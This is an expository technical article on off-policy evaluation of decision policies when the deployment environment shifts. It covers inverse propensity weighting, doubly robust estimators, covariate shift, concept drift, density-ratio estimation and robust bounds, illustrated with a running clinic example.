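# Off-policy evaluation when the deployment environment changes: methods for known and unknown shifts

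## What off-policy evaluation assumes about the future

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. A hospital could use its treatment records to estimate how many patients would recover under a new guideline, and a company could use its log of ads and clicks to estimate how much a new ad-selection system would earn. A live trial would also answer these questions, but trials are slow and expensive, and a bad medical guideline can harm patients during the trial.

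Ordinary off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how a new decision rule would perform in the future. It corrects for the change of decision rule but assumes that everything else stays the same. In a medical setting, for example, it assumes that the same sorts of patients keep arriving and that they respond to treatment as before. If that assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix it. Methods that drop the assumption differ mostly in how much the analyst has to know about the coming change.

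### A single decision

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, a model of one-step decisions. Somebody arrives with observed features, the context $x$. A policy picks an action $a$, a reward $y$ follows, and the episode is over. Policies may be random, so $\pi(a\mid x)$ stands for the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in context $x$. Only the chosen action yields a reward to record: a website finds out whether a visitor clicked the ad on the page, and learns nothing about the ads it left out. (When decisions come in sequence, each one also affects the next situation, and those dynamics can change too.)

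The logging policy $\pi_0$ chose the actions in the data. The evaluated policy $\pi$ is the one whose worth the analyst wants to know. Its policy value is the expected reward if somebody deployed it in a stated environment, and the word "stated" matters. Write $P$ for the logged environment, the distribution that produced the data, and $Q$ for the target environment, in which the policy will run. The value in the logged environment is

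$$V_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)}[y],$$

and $V_Q(\pi)$ is the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$. Much of the literature writes $V(\pi)$ with no subscript, because it has only one environment in view.

Suppose a clinic has a log of 1,000 patients, 700 in group A and 300 in group B. A coin flip decided who got a treatment, so $\pi_0(\text{treat}\mid x)=0.5$ for everybody. Treated patients recover with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. The counts in the log match these probabilities exactly, so 280 of the 350 treated patients in group A recovered, as did 60 of the 150 in group B. The clinic is considering the policy "treat everyone".

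### Three standard estimators

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) reweights the logged rewards. Each record gets the policy weight $w(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the estimate is the weighted average

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i,a_i)\,y_i .$$

A record gets more weight if the evaluated policy would take the recorded action more often than the logging policy did, and zero weight if the evaluated policy would never take it. In the clinic, every treated patient has weight $1/0.5=2$ and every untreated patient has weight 0. The estimate is $(280+60)\times 2/1000=0.68$.

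The direct method starts from a reward model $\hat f(x,a)$, a prediction of the reward given context and action, and averages its predictions over the actions that the evaluated policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a).$$

A model that has learned the two recovery rates gives $(700\times0.8+300\times0.4)/1000$, which is 0.68 again.

The doubly robust estimator takes the direct method's answer and corrects it with the weighted errors that the reward model makes on the log:

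$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{w(x_i,a_i)\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a)\Big\}.$$

Statisticians had long used this construction for incomplete data, such as surveys with missing responses. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied it to contextual bandits in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. It is called doubly robust because the estimate is reliable if either the reward model or the treatment probabilities are accurate. Suppose the clinic's reward model is poor and predicts 0.5 for every treated patient, so the direct method's estimate is 0.5. The model predicted 250 recoveries among the 500 treated patients, but 340 recovered. The correction therefore adds $2\times90/1000=0.18$, which brings the doubly robust estimate back to 0.68.

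Now suppose the reward model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that the coin favoured "no treatment" three to one. The treated patients then get weight 4 instead of 2, and the IPW estimate of the recovery rate is 1.36, which is impossible. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.68 because the model's errors sum to zero, so doubling their weight still adds nothing to the estimate.

With both mistakes at once the doubly robust estimate is 0.86. The analysis by Dudík and colleagues explains the pattern. For a policy that picks one definite action in each context, with a fixed logging policy, the bias is

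$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[(\hat f-f)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0}{\hat\pi_0}\Big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the true expected reward, $\hat\pi_0$ is the analyst's estimate of the logging probability, and all the terms refer to the action that the policy picks. The two errors enter as a product, so the bias vanishes when either one does, and it is small when both are small.

IPW also usually has a much larger variance than the direct method, and that variance grows as the logging policy takes an action less often, because a few records then carry very large weights. For the clinic, the variance formulas in the same paper give a standard error of about 0.030 for IPW and about 0.020 for the doubly robust estimator with a correct reward model.

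Dudík and colleagues tested these estimators on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by revealing the loss for one randomly chosen label per example. Over 500 repetitions on each dataset, IPW and the doubly robust estimator showed no bias, and the doubly robust estimator had less variance than IPW. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted badly. The comparison was fair for its purpose, but it didn't test the estimators in a changed environment, because the simulated log and the ground truth came from the same half of each dataset.

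### What the log has to contain

All of this rests on two conditions about how the data arose. One is overlap, which requires that the logging policy could have taken any action the evaluated policy might take, so $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$. Without overlap, the log has no rewards for some of these actions, and IPW counts them as zero without warning. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, restate the size of the resulting bias, which is the expected reward the policy would have earned from the missing actions. If the clinic had never treated anyone in group B, IPW would give $280\times2/1000=0.56$ for "treat everyone", which is too low by group B's contribution of $0.3\times0.4=0.12$.

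In practice, an evaluated policy often chooses actions that the logging policy had no chance of choosing in the same context. This happens when the logging policy always makes the same choice in a given context and the evaluated policy makes a different one. It also happens with actions that didn't exist when the log began. A reward model can fill these gaps, but only by extrapolating.

The overlap condition is stricter when the environment changes, because the log must then cover the target environment's contexts as well as the target policy's actions. If the target clinic also sees a group C that is absent from the log, reweighting the data from groups A and B cannot provide group C's recovery rate.

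The other condition is the absence of unmeasured confounding. Given the recorded context, the choice of action must be independent of how the person would have fared under each action. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, illustrate a violation with exercise and heart disease. Genes may influence both how much a person exercises and how likely that person is to fall ill, so comparing exercisers with non-exercisers mixes the effect of exercise with the effect of genes. Assigning actions at random removes this problem, but it usually remains when doctors choose the treatment, because they react to things that aren't recorded. Ge and colleagues add a third, more technical requirement, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome and that "treatment" means the same thing for everybody.

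Confounding and environmental change are separate problems. Confounding distorts the estimate even if the future repeats the past, while results from a perfectly randomized trial may not hold next year if the environment changes. Most of the literature handles one problem and assumes the other is absent. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) is an exception that studies policy learning when both occur.

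### The factors that ordinary OPE leaves alone

The probability of a logged record splits into three factors, one for each step of the decision:

$$p(x)\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,a).$$

Nature supplies the context, the logging policy supplies the action, and nature supplies the reward. In the target environment the same record would have probability $q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,a)$. To turn logged rewards into an estimate of $V_Q(\pi)$, one would have to weight each of them by the ratio of the two:

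$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\times\frac{q(y\mid x,a)}{p(y\mid x,a)}.$$

The middle ratio is the policy weight $w(x,a)$. Ordinary OPE computes it and sets the other two to 1. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that conventional methods estimate how the policy would have performed in the past, and practitioners then use that estimate as a forecast. The forecast is sound only if $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x,a)$ stay constant. Some current work still assumes stationarity; *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), for instance, has contexts arriving from a stationary distribution.

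A change in the leftmost factor is called covariate shift. The mix of contexts changes, but rewards given context and action do not. Suppose the clinic's owners open a second site where each group makes up half the patients. "Treat everyone" is worth $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.60$ there. All three estimators still give 0.68 because their formulas use no information about the second site, so their agreement is not evidence that 0.68 is correct for that site.

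The confidence interval does not account for the shift either. With the doubly robust standard error of 0.020, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.72 and misses the true value. A log of 100,000 patients would shrink it to roughly 0.676 to 0.684, which still misses. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, explain that under covariate shift the standard estimators are not consistent for the value in the new population, meaning that they do not converge to it as data accumulate. Randomizing the treatment does not help, because a trial's design fixes $\pi_0$ but leaves the density ratio $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ unknown.

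Despite its name, the doubly robust estimator does not account for a change in environment any more than the other estimators do. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) makes this point explicitly. The estimator is robust to errors in the models of rewards or logging probabilities within a single unchanged environment.

Covariate shift can occur inside a single log. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) deals with a tutoring setting where the context is a student's proficiency, estimated from everything the student did. Later rounds of practice include only the students who kept going, who may be more motivated or more able than those who left. They have also produced more data, so their proficiency estimates are more precise and less pulled toward the average, and the spread of contexts widens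 from round to round. The spread would widen even if the students who stayed were a random sample of those who started, because this effect comes entirely from the measurement.

Concept drift is a change in the last factor, $p(y\mid x,a)$, so the same people respond differently to the same action. If the clinic's patient mix stayed the same but the treatment's success rate in group A fell from 0.8 to 0.6, "treat everyone" would be worth $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$. Blanchet and colleagues give a commercial example in which the right product to recommend differs between markets, even for customers of the same age and education. Young, highly educated customers in the United States may store personal data in the cloud, while the same segment in an emerging market with different privacy rules may prefer flash drives.

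Covariate shift and concept drift call for different treatment because different data reveal them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that an analyst can often measure covariate shift, since contexts from the target environment are frequently available before anyone deploys a policy there. Concept drift shows up only in rewards, which the target environment has not yet produced. They therefore estimate and correct for covariate shift, and plan for the worst case of concept drift.

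This division is useful, but it depends on which variables the log includes. If the clinic had not recorded each patient's group, the second site's different mix would look like concept drift, because the same visible context and treatment would have a recovery rate of 0.60 instead of 0.68. Blanchet and colleagues attribute concept drift to such hidden cultural, political or environmental characteristics, which differ between populations and affect outcomes but don't appear in the data. Recording more context can therefore turn some concept drift into covariate shift, but it makes the density ratio harder to estimate.

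### One formula for known and unknown changes

If the analyst doesn't know $Q$, the next best thing is a collection $\mathcal U$ of environments that might turn out to be $Q$, called an uncertainty set. The policy's worst-case value is the lowest value it has anywhere in that set:

$$V_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,a)}[y].$$

The policy factor is the same for every member of the set, because the policy is the one thing the analyst controls. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) builds on this kind of expression, which covers both known and unknown shifts. If $\mathcal U$ contains only the true target, the formula returns the policy's value in that target. If $\mathcal U$ contains the true target and other environments, the formula returns a lower bound on that value. Adding environments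 to the set protects against more possible shifts, but it can lower the bound and never raise it.

In the clinic example, let $s$ be the share of patients in group A. If recovery rates don't change, "treat everyone" has value $0.8s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.4s$.

| Environments in $\mathcal U$ | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| $s=0.7$ only, as in the log | 0.68 |
| $s$ between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.64 |
| $s$ between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.60 |
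| any $s$ | 0.40 |
| any $s$ and any recovery rates | 0 |

If the second site has $s=0.5$, the guarantees of 0.68 and 0.64 are too high, 0.60 is exact, and 0.40 is true but might lead the owners to reject a treatment worth having. The last line is true of every policy, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Whether a guarantee is both true and useful depends on how $\mathcal U$ is chosen, which takes knowledge from outside the log.

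Singh and colleagues sorted earlier work by how much is known about the shift beforehand. They place the covariate-shift method of Kato and colleagues among work on shifts that are "fully known in advance". Other work deals with shifts about which people know little or nothing, which they consider more common in practice. The division is a good but rough starting point. "Fully known" overstates what Kato and colleagues know, since they estimate $r(x)$ from a sample of contexts from the target population and assume that rewards given context and action have not changed. The two studies that Singh and colleagues cite for the little-known case evaluate prediction models, so they involve no change of policy to correct for.

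Between complete knowledge of $Q$ and complete ignorance lie several states that analysts actually find themselves in:

- Contexts from the target are on hand. The second site sends its patient register, so the analyst can count the groups, but nobody there has received the treatment yet. This is where Kato and colleagues work.
- Related environments have logs of their own. Natsubori and colleagues consider hospitals that differ both in their patients and in how those patients respond, and use the other hospitals' records to supplement a thin log from the target.
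- The environment changes with some regularity over time. Shimizu and colleagues look for recurring effects such as weekdays, seasons and holidays. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, allow outside events, the system's own past decisions, or both to cause the change, and assume that the way things change is itself fixed.
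- An expert can name the variables that may shift but can't say where they will end up. A doctor might expect the second site to have an older population and see no reason for the drug to work differently at a given age. Singh and colleagues designed their own method for this case.
- Only a limit on the size of the change is available. Blanchet and colleagues admit every environment within a chosen statistical distance of the logged one, the radius $\delta$, and let contexts and rewards change together. Wang and colleagues hold the contexts fixed and apply the limit to rewards alone. A ratio cap $\kappa$ is another way to set the limit: no part of the population may become more than $\kappa$ times as common as it was. Even here the analyst knows something, because neither kind of limit admits a group that the log never contained.

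## Reweighting to a target population whose contexts are observed

The clinic's owners now want to offer the treatment at a hospital where 40% of patients are in group A and 60% are in group B. The analyst has the clinic's full log, but only a patient register from the hospital, where nobody has had the treatment yet.

Kato and colleagues built their method for this common situation. A company often tries an ad in one region before running it in others, where it already knows a good deal about the people. A drug trial enrolls volunteers, while health records describe the wider population that would get the drug. The log holds $n_P$ records drawn from $p(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)$, and the register holds $n_Q$ contexts $z$ drawn independently from $q$.

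Like ordinary OPE, the method needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Overlap here requires both weights, $r(x)$ and $w(x,a)$, to be bounded. The method also needs transportability: an action must have the same average reward in a given context in both populations, though the rest of the reward distribution may differ.

### Building the estimator

If the analyst knew the weights, weighting alone would be enough. Multiplying each logged reward by $r(x)w(x,a)$ would correct for both the change in contexts and the change in policy. For the hospital, $r$ is $0.4/0.7=0.571$ in group A and $0.6/0.3=2$ in group B. Treated patients also have policy weight 2, so their combined weights are 1.143 in group A and 4 in group B. The clinic saw 280 recoveries among treated patients in group A and 60 in group B, so the estimate is $(280\times1.143+60\times4)/1000=0.56$.

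A correct reward model leads to the same number. Averaged over the register, its predictions come to $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.4=0.56$.

Kato and colleagues combine the two routes:

$$\hat V_Q=\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P}\hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(x_i,a_i)\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)+\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Q}\sum_a\pi(a\mid z_j)\,\hat f(z_j,a).$$

This estimator has the same two parts as the ordinary doubly robust estimator, but its direct method averages over the register and its correction uses both weights. Together, the weights make each logged error count as often as it would occur at the hospital under the evaluated policy.

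The poor reward model from before predicts 0.5 for every treated patient, so the register term is 0.5. In the log, group A had 105 more recoveries than the model predicted and group B had 15 fewer. After weighting, these errors become $+120$ and $-60$, so the correction is $60/1000=0.06$ and the estimate is again $0.5+0.06=0.56$.

### Why one correct ingredient is enough

The estimator is consistent if either the product $rw$ or the reward model $f$ is correct. If only the weights are correct, the weighted log term subtracts the model's average prediction in the target and the register term adds it back, leaving the weighted average of the rewards. If only the model is correct, the weighted prediction errors still average to zero, as in ordinary OPE, and the register term alone estimates the policy's value in the target.

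When both are wrong, the bias for fixed $\hat r$, $\hat w$ and $\hat f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(\hat r\hat w-rw)(f-\hat f)\big],$$

where the average runs over contexts and actions in the log. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) derives this identity for a much wider class of averages. It has the same form as the bias in ordinary OPE, a product of two errors, but the weight error now includes mistakes about the population as well as mistakes about the logging policy.

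A randomized trial therefore no longer guarantees consistency, because its design determines $w$ but not $r$. Suppose the analyst uses the correct policy weight of 2 but leaves out the density ratio (so $\hat r=1$), and uses the reward model that always predicts 0.5. The correction is $2\times(105-15)/1000=0.18$ and the estimate is 0.68, which is the value at the old clinic. This is too high by 0.12, even though the treatment probabilities are correct and the calculation used the register. Kato and colleagues warn that without the density ratio, the doubly robust estimator depends entirely on its reward model.

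### Estimating the density ratio

The analyst can estimate $r$ by counting when there are only two groups, but needs a model when there are dozens of continuous features, because no two patients then have the same context.

One could estimate $p$ and $q$ separately and divide. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls this the naive approach. Where the estimate of $p$ is close to zero, a small error in it produces a large error in the ratio. The same review describes methods that estimate the ratio directly. One of them trains a classifier to tell log contexts from target contexts and converts its probabilities into odds. Suppose the hospital's register has 500 patients. Group B then has 300 patients in the log and 300 in the register, so the odds are 1. Multiplying by $1000/500$ to adjust for the different sample sizes gives the correct ratio of 2.

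Kato and colleagues use least-squares importance fitting. The aim is a function $s(x)$ with the smallest possible squared distance from the true ratio, which looks impossible because nobody has observed the true ratio. Expanding the square removes the difficulty:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[(s-r)^2]=\mathbb{E}_p[s^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathbb{E}_p[r^2].$$

The middle term uses $\mathbb{E}_p[s\,r]=\mathbb{E}_q[s]$, which holds because $r=q/p$. The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so the analyst can ignore it and minimize

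$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[s^2]-\mathbb{E}_q[s].$$

We compute the average under $p$ from the log and the average under $q$ from the register. For the two groups, we minimize $\frac12(0.7s_A^2+0.3s_B^2)-(0.4s_A+0.6s_B)$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $s_A=0.4/0.7$ and $s_B=0.6/0.3$, the same ratios we found by counting. In practice, we choose $s$ from a flexible family of functions and add a penalty to discourage extreme ones.

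A true density ratio can't be negative, and its average over the log must be 1 (here $0.7\times0.571+0.3\times2=1$). A fitted ratio can violate both conditions. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps the least-squares objective and the non-negativity requirement. It fits the ratio with a neural network, adds calibration constraints, and controls the average squared ratio to limit very large weights.

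### Cross-fitting

A flexible reward model can overfit the rewards it was trained on. Its errors on those records are then smaller than its errors on new records would be, which makes the correction term too small. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits both the log and the register into parts, fits $\hat r$, $\hat w$ and $\hat f$ on all parts but one, and evaluates the formula on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the results.

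Cross-fitting lets Kato and colleagues use random forests, neural networks and other models too complex for the classical theory. These models converge slowly, but the errors in the weights and the reward model enter the estimate as a product, so each error only needs to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n=n_P+n_Q$. At $n=10{,}000$, that means errors of around 0.1 each and a product of around 0.01, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error. One model may also converge more slowly if the other converges fast enough to compensate, which *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) calls rate double robustness.

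With plain weighting, the error in the estimated ratio is not multiplied by a second error. According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), this standard approach is highly sensitive to errors in the ratio and performs poorly unless the ratio converges almost as fast as a simple parametric model would. That paper studies prediction, with no change of policy, but the weakness carries over to OPE, where weighting also needs an accurate $w$. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), also about covariate shift in general, presents a method that remains reliable even when the ratio estimate doesn't converge to the truth.

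The kernel version of least-squares fitting converges fast enough under its assumptions. But its rate depends on the smaller of the two samples, so with a register of only a few dozen patients, the estimated ratio can be inaccurate no matter how long the log is.

### The efficiency bound

The efficiency bound is the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions. For this problem, the bound that Kato and colleagues derive, divided by $n$, is

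$$\frac{1}{n_P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[r^2w^2\,\mathrm{var}(y\mid x,a)\big]+\frac{1}{n_Q}\,\mathrm{var}_q\big[v(z)\big],\qquad v(z)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)f(z,a).$$

The term with $n_P$ comes from estimating the rewards from a log. It is large when rewards are noisy in contexts and actions that carry large weights. The term with $n_Q$ comes from having only a sample of the target population. It is large when the policy works much better for some people than for others, since the estimate then depends on which people are in the register.

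For the hospital, with a log of 1,000 and a register of 500, the log term is 0.00065 and the register term is 0.00008. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.027, compared with 0.020 without a shift. Doubling the register would reduce it only to 0.026, while doubling the log would reduce it to 0.020.

Group B accounts for 89% of the log term because its 150 treated patients carry weight 4 and represent 60% of the hospital's patients. Treating 150 more group B patients at the clinic would lower the standard error to 0.021, almost as much as doubling the entire log would, with fewer new patients.

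Knowing $p(x)$ and $\pi_0$ exactly doesn't change the bound, because the policy's value in the target doesn't depend on either. With plain weighting, Kato and colleagues find that using the true $\pi_0$ gives a larger variance than estimating it from the log. For the hospital, their formulas give standard errors of about 0.033 with the true probabilities and 0.027 with the estimated ones. When a fair coin assigns treatment, the treated fraction of a group is rarely exactly half, and dividing by the actual fraction removes some of this chance imbalance. The advantage depends on smoothness conditions that may not hold in practice, so it isn't a reason to discard known probabilities.

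### How well it worked in experiments

Kato and colleagues tested the method on classification datasets turned into bandit problems. They drew 800 examples from each dataset and split them into a log (70%) and a target sample (30%). The probability that an example went into the log depended on the sum of its first five features. They trained a classifier on the log and used it as a deterministic policy. The evaluated policy mixed this policy (90%) with random choice (10%). The three logging policies gave the classifier weights of 70%, 40% and 0%.

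The table shows mean squared errors over 20 repetitions for two of the datasets. The weighting estimator uses the least-squares density ratio, and the two direct methods differ in how they fit the reward model.

| Dataset | Classifier's weight in the logging policy | Doubly robust | Weighting | Direct, kernel regression | Direct, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satimage | 70% | 0.107 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
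| satimage | 40% | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.134 | 0.177 |
| satimage | 0% | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.336 | 0.372 |
| vehicle | 70% | 0.029 | 0.568 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| vehicle | 40% | 0.019 | 0.576 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| vehicle | 0% | 0.037 | 0.233 | 0.213 | 0.210 |

The doubly robust estimator does best on the vehicle data, but weighting has lower error than it in all three satimage settings, and in one of them so do both direct methods. These results only partly support Kato and colleagues' conclusion that the doubly robust estimator generally does best. A stronger argument for it is that its worst error is 0.154, compared with 0.576 for weighting and 0.372 for the direct method. Weighting with separately estimated densities had errors above 1.0 in all six settings, which supports the warning about dividing one estimated density by another.

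The errors are also large in absolute terms. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.154 means a typical error of about 0.39, and even the best result on the vehicle data has a typical error of about 0.14. The comparison leaves out OPE without the shift correction, so it doesn't show how much the correction reduced the error.

The doubly robust estimator did better at choosing a policy than at estimating its value. When Kato and colleagues picked the policy with the highest estimated value, this estimator led to the best policy in all six settings. For example, on satimage with a random logging policy, the policy it chose achieved 0.652, against 0.465 for the one chosen with the direct method. An estimator can still rank policies well if its errors are similar across all of them.

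### What the register cannot reveal

Now suppose treated patients in group B recover at a rate of 0.2 at the hospital, half the rate at the clinic. Perhaps they arrive at a later stage of the disease, which the register doesn't record. The true value of "treat everyone" is then $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=0.44$. The estimate is still 0.56, with a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.61.

The transportability assumption has failed, but the analyst cannot detect this from the available data because all the rewards come from the clinic. The density ratio is right, the reward model fits the clinic perfectly, and weighting and the direct method give the same wrong estimate. A larger register would only make the analyst more confident in that estimate. Checking the assumption requires rewards from outside the clinic.

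A small pilot at the hospital would help a lot in checking whether the clinic's recovery rate holds there. Among 50 treated patients in group B, we would expect 20 recoveries at the clinic's rate and 10 at the true rate, a gap of almost three standard errors. Logs from other hospitals can also help, though those hospitals may also differ from the target.

The policy itself can also make the register out of date. If a bank publishes its lending rules, applicants may change their behaviour to meet them, and the contexts after deployment will then differ from those in any earlier register. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) studies this strategic covariate shift. Its estimator has the same two-part structure, a direct estimate plus weighted residuals, but the weights must also account for how people respond to each policy. This requires a stronger form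 of overlap, in which any combination of original features, changed features and treatments that can occur under the evaluated policy must also have been possible under the logging policy.

### When the log is thin where the target is not

Large density ratios inflate the standard error well before overlap fails completely. If the clinic's log had contained 30 patients from group B instead of 300, the ratio for that group would be 20. Roughly 15 of them would be treated, each with weight 40, and together they would carry about 60% of the total weight. The standard error would rise from 0.027 to about 0.077.

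Much of the theory excludes such cases by assuming that the ratio has an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates ratios without that assumption, but for regression problems, not policy values. For a group with no records, the analyst has only the reward model's extrapolation. *Optimal Policy Adaptation under Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that extrapolation makes the direct method perform poorly when the two populations differ a lot. The paper also derives an efficiency bound and an efficient estimator for choosing policies in a new population.

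Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, change how the reward model extrapolates by setting up a game between a predictor and an adversary. The adversary tries to make the predictor do badly on the target population by choosing how rewards depend on contexts and actions. Its choice must match the log's mean squared reward and mean product of the reward with each feature. The predictor's score is its improvement over a base prediction that the analyst fixes in advance, a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.

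The best prediction in this game is also a normal distribution. Its mean, after some rearranging, is a weighted average:

$$\mu(x,a)=\lambda\,m(x,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2\theta W(x,a)}{2\theta W(x,a)+1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $m(x,a)$ is a linear prediction learned from the log, $\theta$ is a learned parameter, and $W=1/(rw)$ measures how common a context and action are in the log compared with the target. The prediction stays close to $m$ when $W$ is large and approaches $\mu_0$ as $W$ approaches zero. If 10% of the hospital's patients belonged to a group C that the clinic never saw, their predicted recovery rate would be exactly $\mu_0$, so changing $\mu_0$ from 0 to 1 would raise the estimated value by 0.1.

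The fallback is therefore conservative only if the analyst picks a pessimistic $\mu_0$. It keeps the model from extrapolating wildly but doesn't give a lower bound on the policy's value.

Guo and colleagues insert these predictions into the direct method and into doubly robust estimators. (Their published formula for the direct method averages over the logged contexts, but the target value requires the target's contexts.) With high probability, the bias of the direct method is at most

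$$\sqrt{\,m\,C\,T_n+(1-m)\,H\,}.$$

In this formula, $m$ is the share of the target that has some support in the log, $C$ is an upper limit on $rw$, and $H$ is the mean squared error of the base prediction. $T_n$ collects the average predicted variance, optimization error, model complexity and sampling error. As the supported share shrinks, the bound stays finite and approaches $\sqrt H$.

That is a real but modest guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the base prediction is 0.5, then $H$ is at most 0.25 and the bound approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing 0.5 for every policy. Contexts that are rare in the log but not absent still make $C$ large. And the predicted variance in $T_n$ doesn't vanish as data accumulate, so the bound remains above zero even with perfect overlap. (Guo and colleagues prove consistency separately, for the case where $W$ stays away from zero.)

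Their experiments covered 1,260 conditions, using nine classification datasets, ten logging policies, three kinds of evaluated policy and two ways of shifting the contexts. They compared families of estimators, each consisting of a direct method and two doubly robust estimators built on it, and counted how often each family contained the most accurate estimator. They also used self-normalized weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights, as another baseline.

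| Family | Best when the ratio is known | Best when the ratio is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, policy and context shift | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression, policy shift only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression with the ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary direct method | 148 | 265 |
| Self-normalized weighting | 40 | 60 |

Guo and colleagues report that their methods won over 72% of the conditions. That figure pools both columns and both versions of the method. With estimated ratios, which are what an analyst usually has, the two versions won 851 of 1,260 conditions, or 68%. The version designed for context shift won only 161, fewer than the ordinary direct method. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of contexts being harder to estimate than the logging policy. A reward model that used a poor estimate of the density ratio did worse than one that ignored the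 context shift.

The counts also overstate how well every family would do in practice, because the comparison picks each family's best member after the fact, which an analyst with no target rewards can't do. A separate test shifted only the policy, with a logging policy that chose one action 91%, 95% or 99% of the time. At 91%, the self-normalized doubly robust estimator was best in 30 conditions and the robust direct method in 6. At 99%, each was best in 18. As the weights become more extreme, the weighted correction loses its advantage over a carefully built reward model.

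### Allowing for errors in the selection weights

A density ratio can also be wrong because its model is wrong or because unrecorded factors affected who entered the log. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, let the analyst state how large such errors might be. They assume a trial with known treatment probabilities and a sample of contexts from the target population. A model estimates the odds that a person with context $x$ belongs to the target population rather than the trial. These selection odds are proportional to $r(x)$.

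The true odds may also depend on an unmeasured factor $u$. Ek and Zachariah assume that the true odds differ from the estimated ones by at most a factor $\Gamma$ in either direction:

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\text{true selection odds given }x\text{ and }u}{\text{estimated selection odds given }x}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

Setting $\Gamma=1$ assumes the model is perfect. A larger $\Gamma$ allows for model misspecification, estimation error and hidden differences between the populations, all at once. Outcomes must still follow the same distribution in both populations given $x$, $u$ and the action.

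Their method produces a limit $\ell$ such that the loss of a future patient in the target population stays below $\ell$ with a chosen probability, say 90%, rather than an estimate of the average outcome. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so small is good.) The method uses one part of the trial data to set an upper bound on the future patient's weight, and the other part to make a pessimistic estimate of the share of losses at or below any given level. This estimate divides the weights of records with losses up to that level by $\Gamma$, multiplies the weights of records with larger losses by $\Gamma$, and counts the future patient's possible weight with the larger losses. The limit $\ell$ is the smallest level at which the estimated share is high enough. The guarantee holds for finite samples and doesn't require any particular distribution of the data.

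For a yes-or-no outcome the calculation gives a lower bound on the recovery rate, which is the policy value itself. With $\Gamma=1$ and a very large trial, the bound for the hospital is 0.56. With $\Gamma=2$ it is

$$\frac{0.56/2}{0.56/2+0.44\times2}\approx0.24.$$

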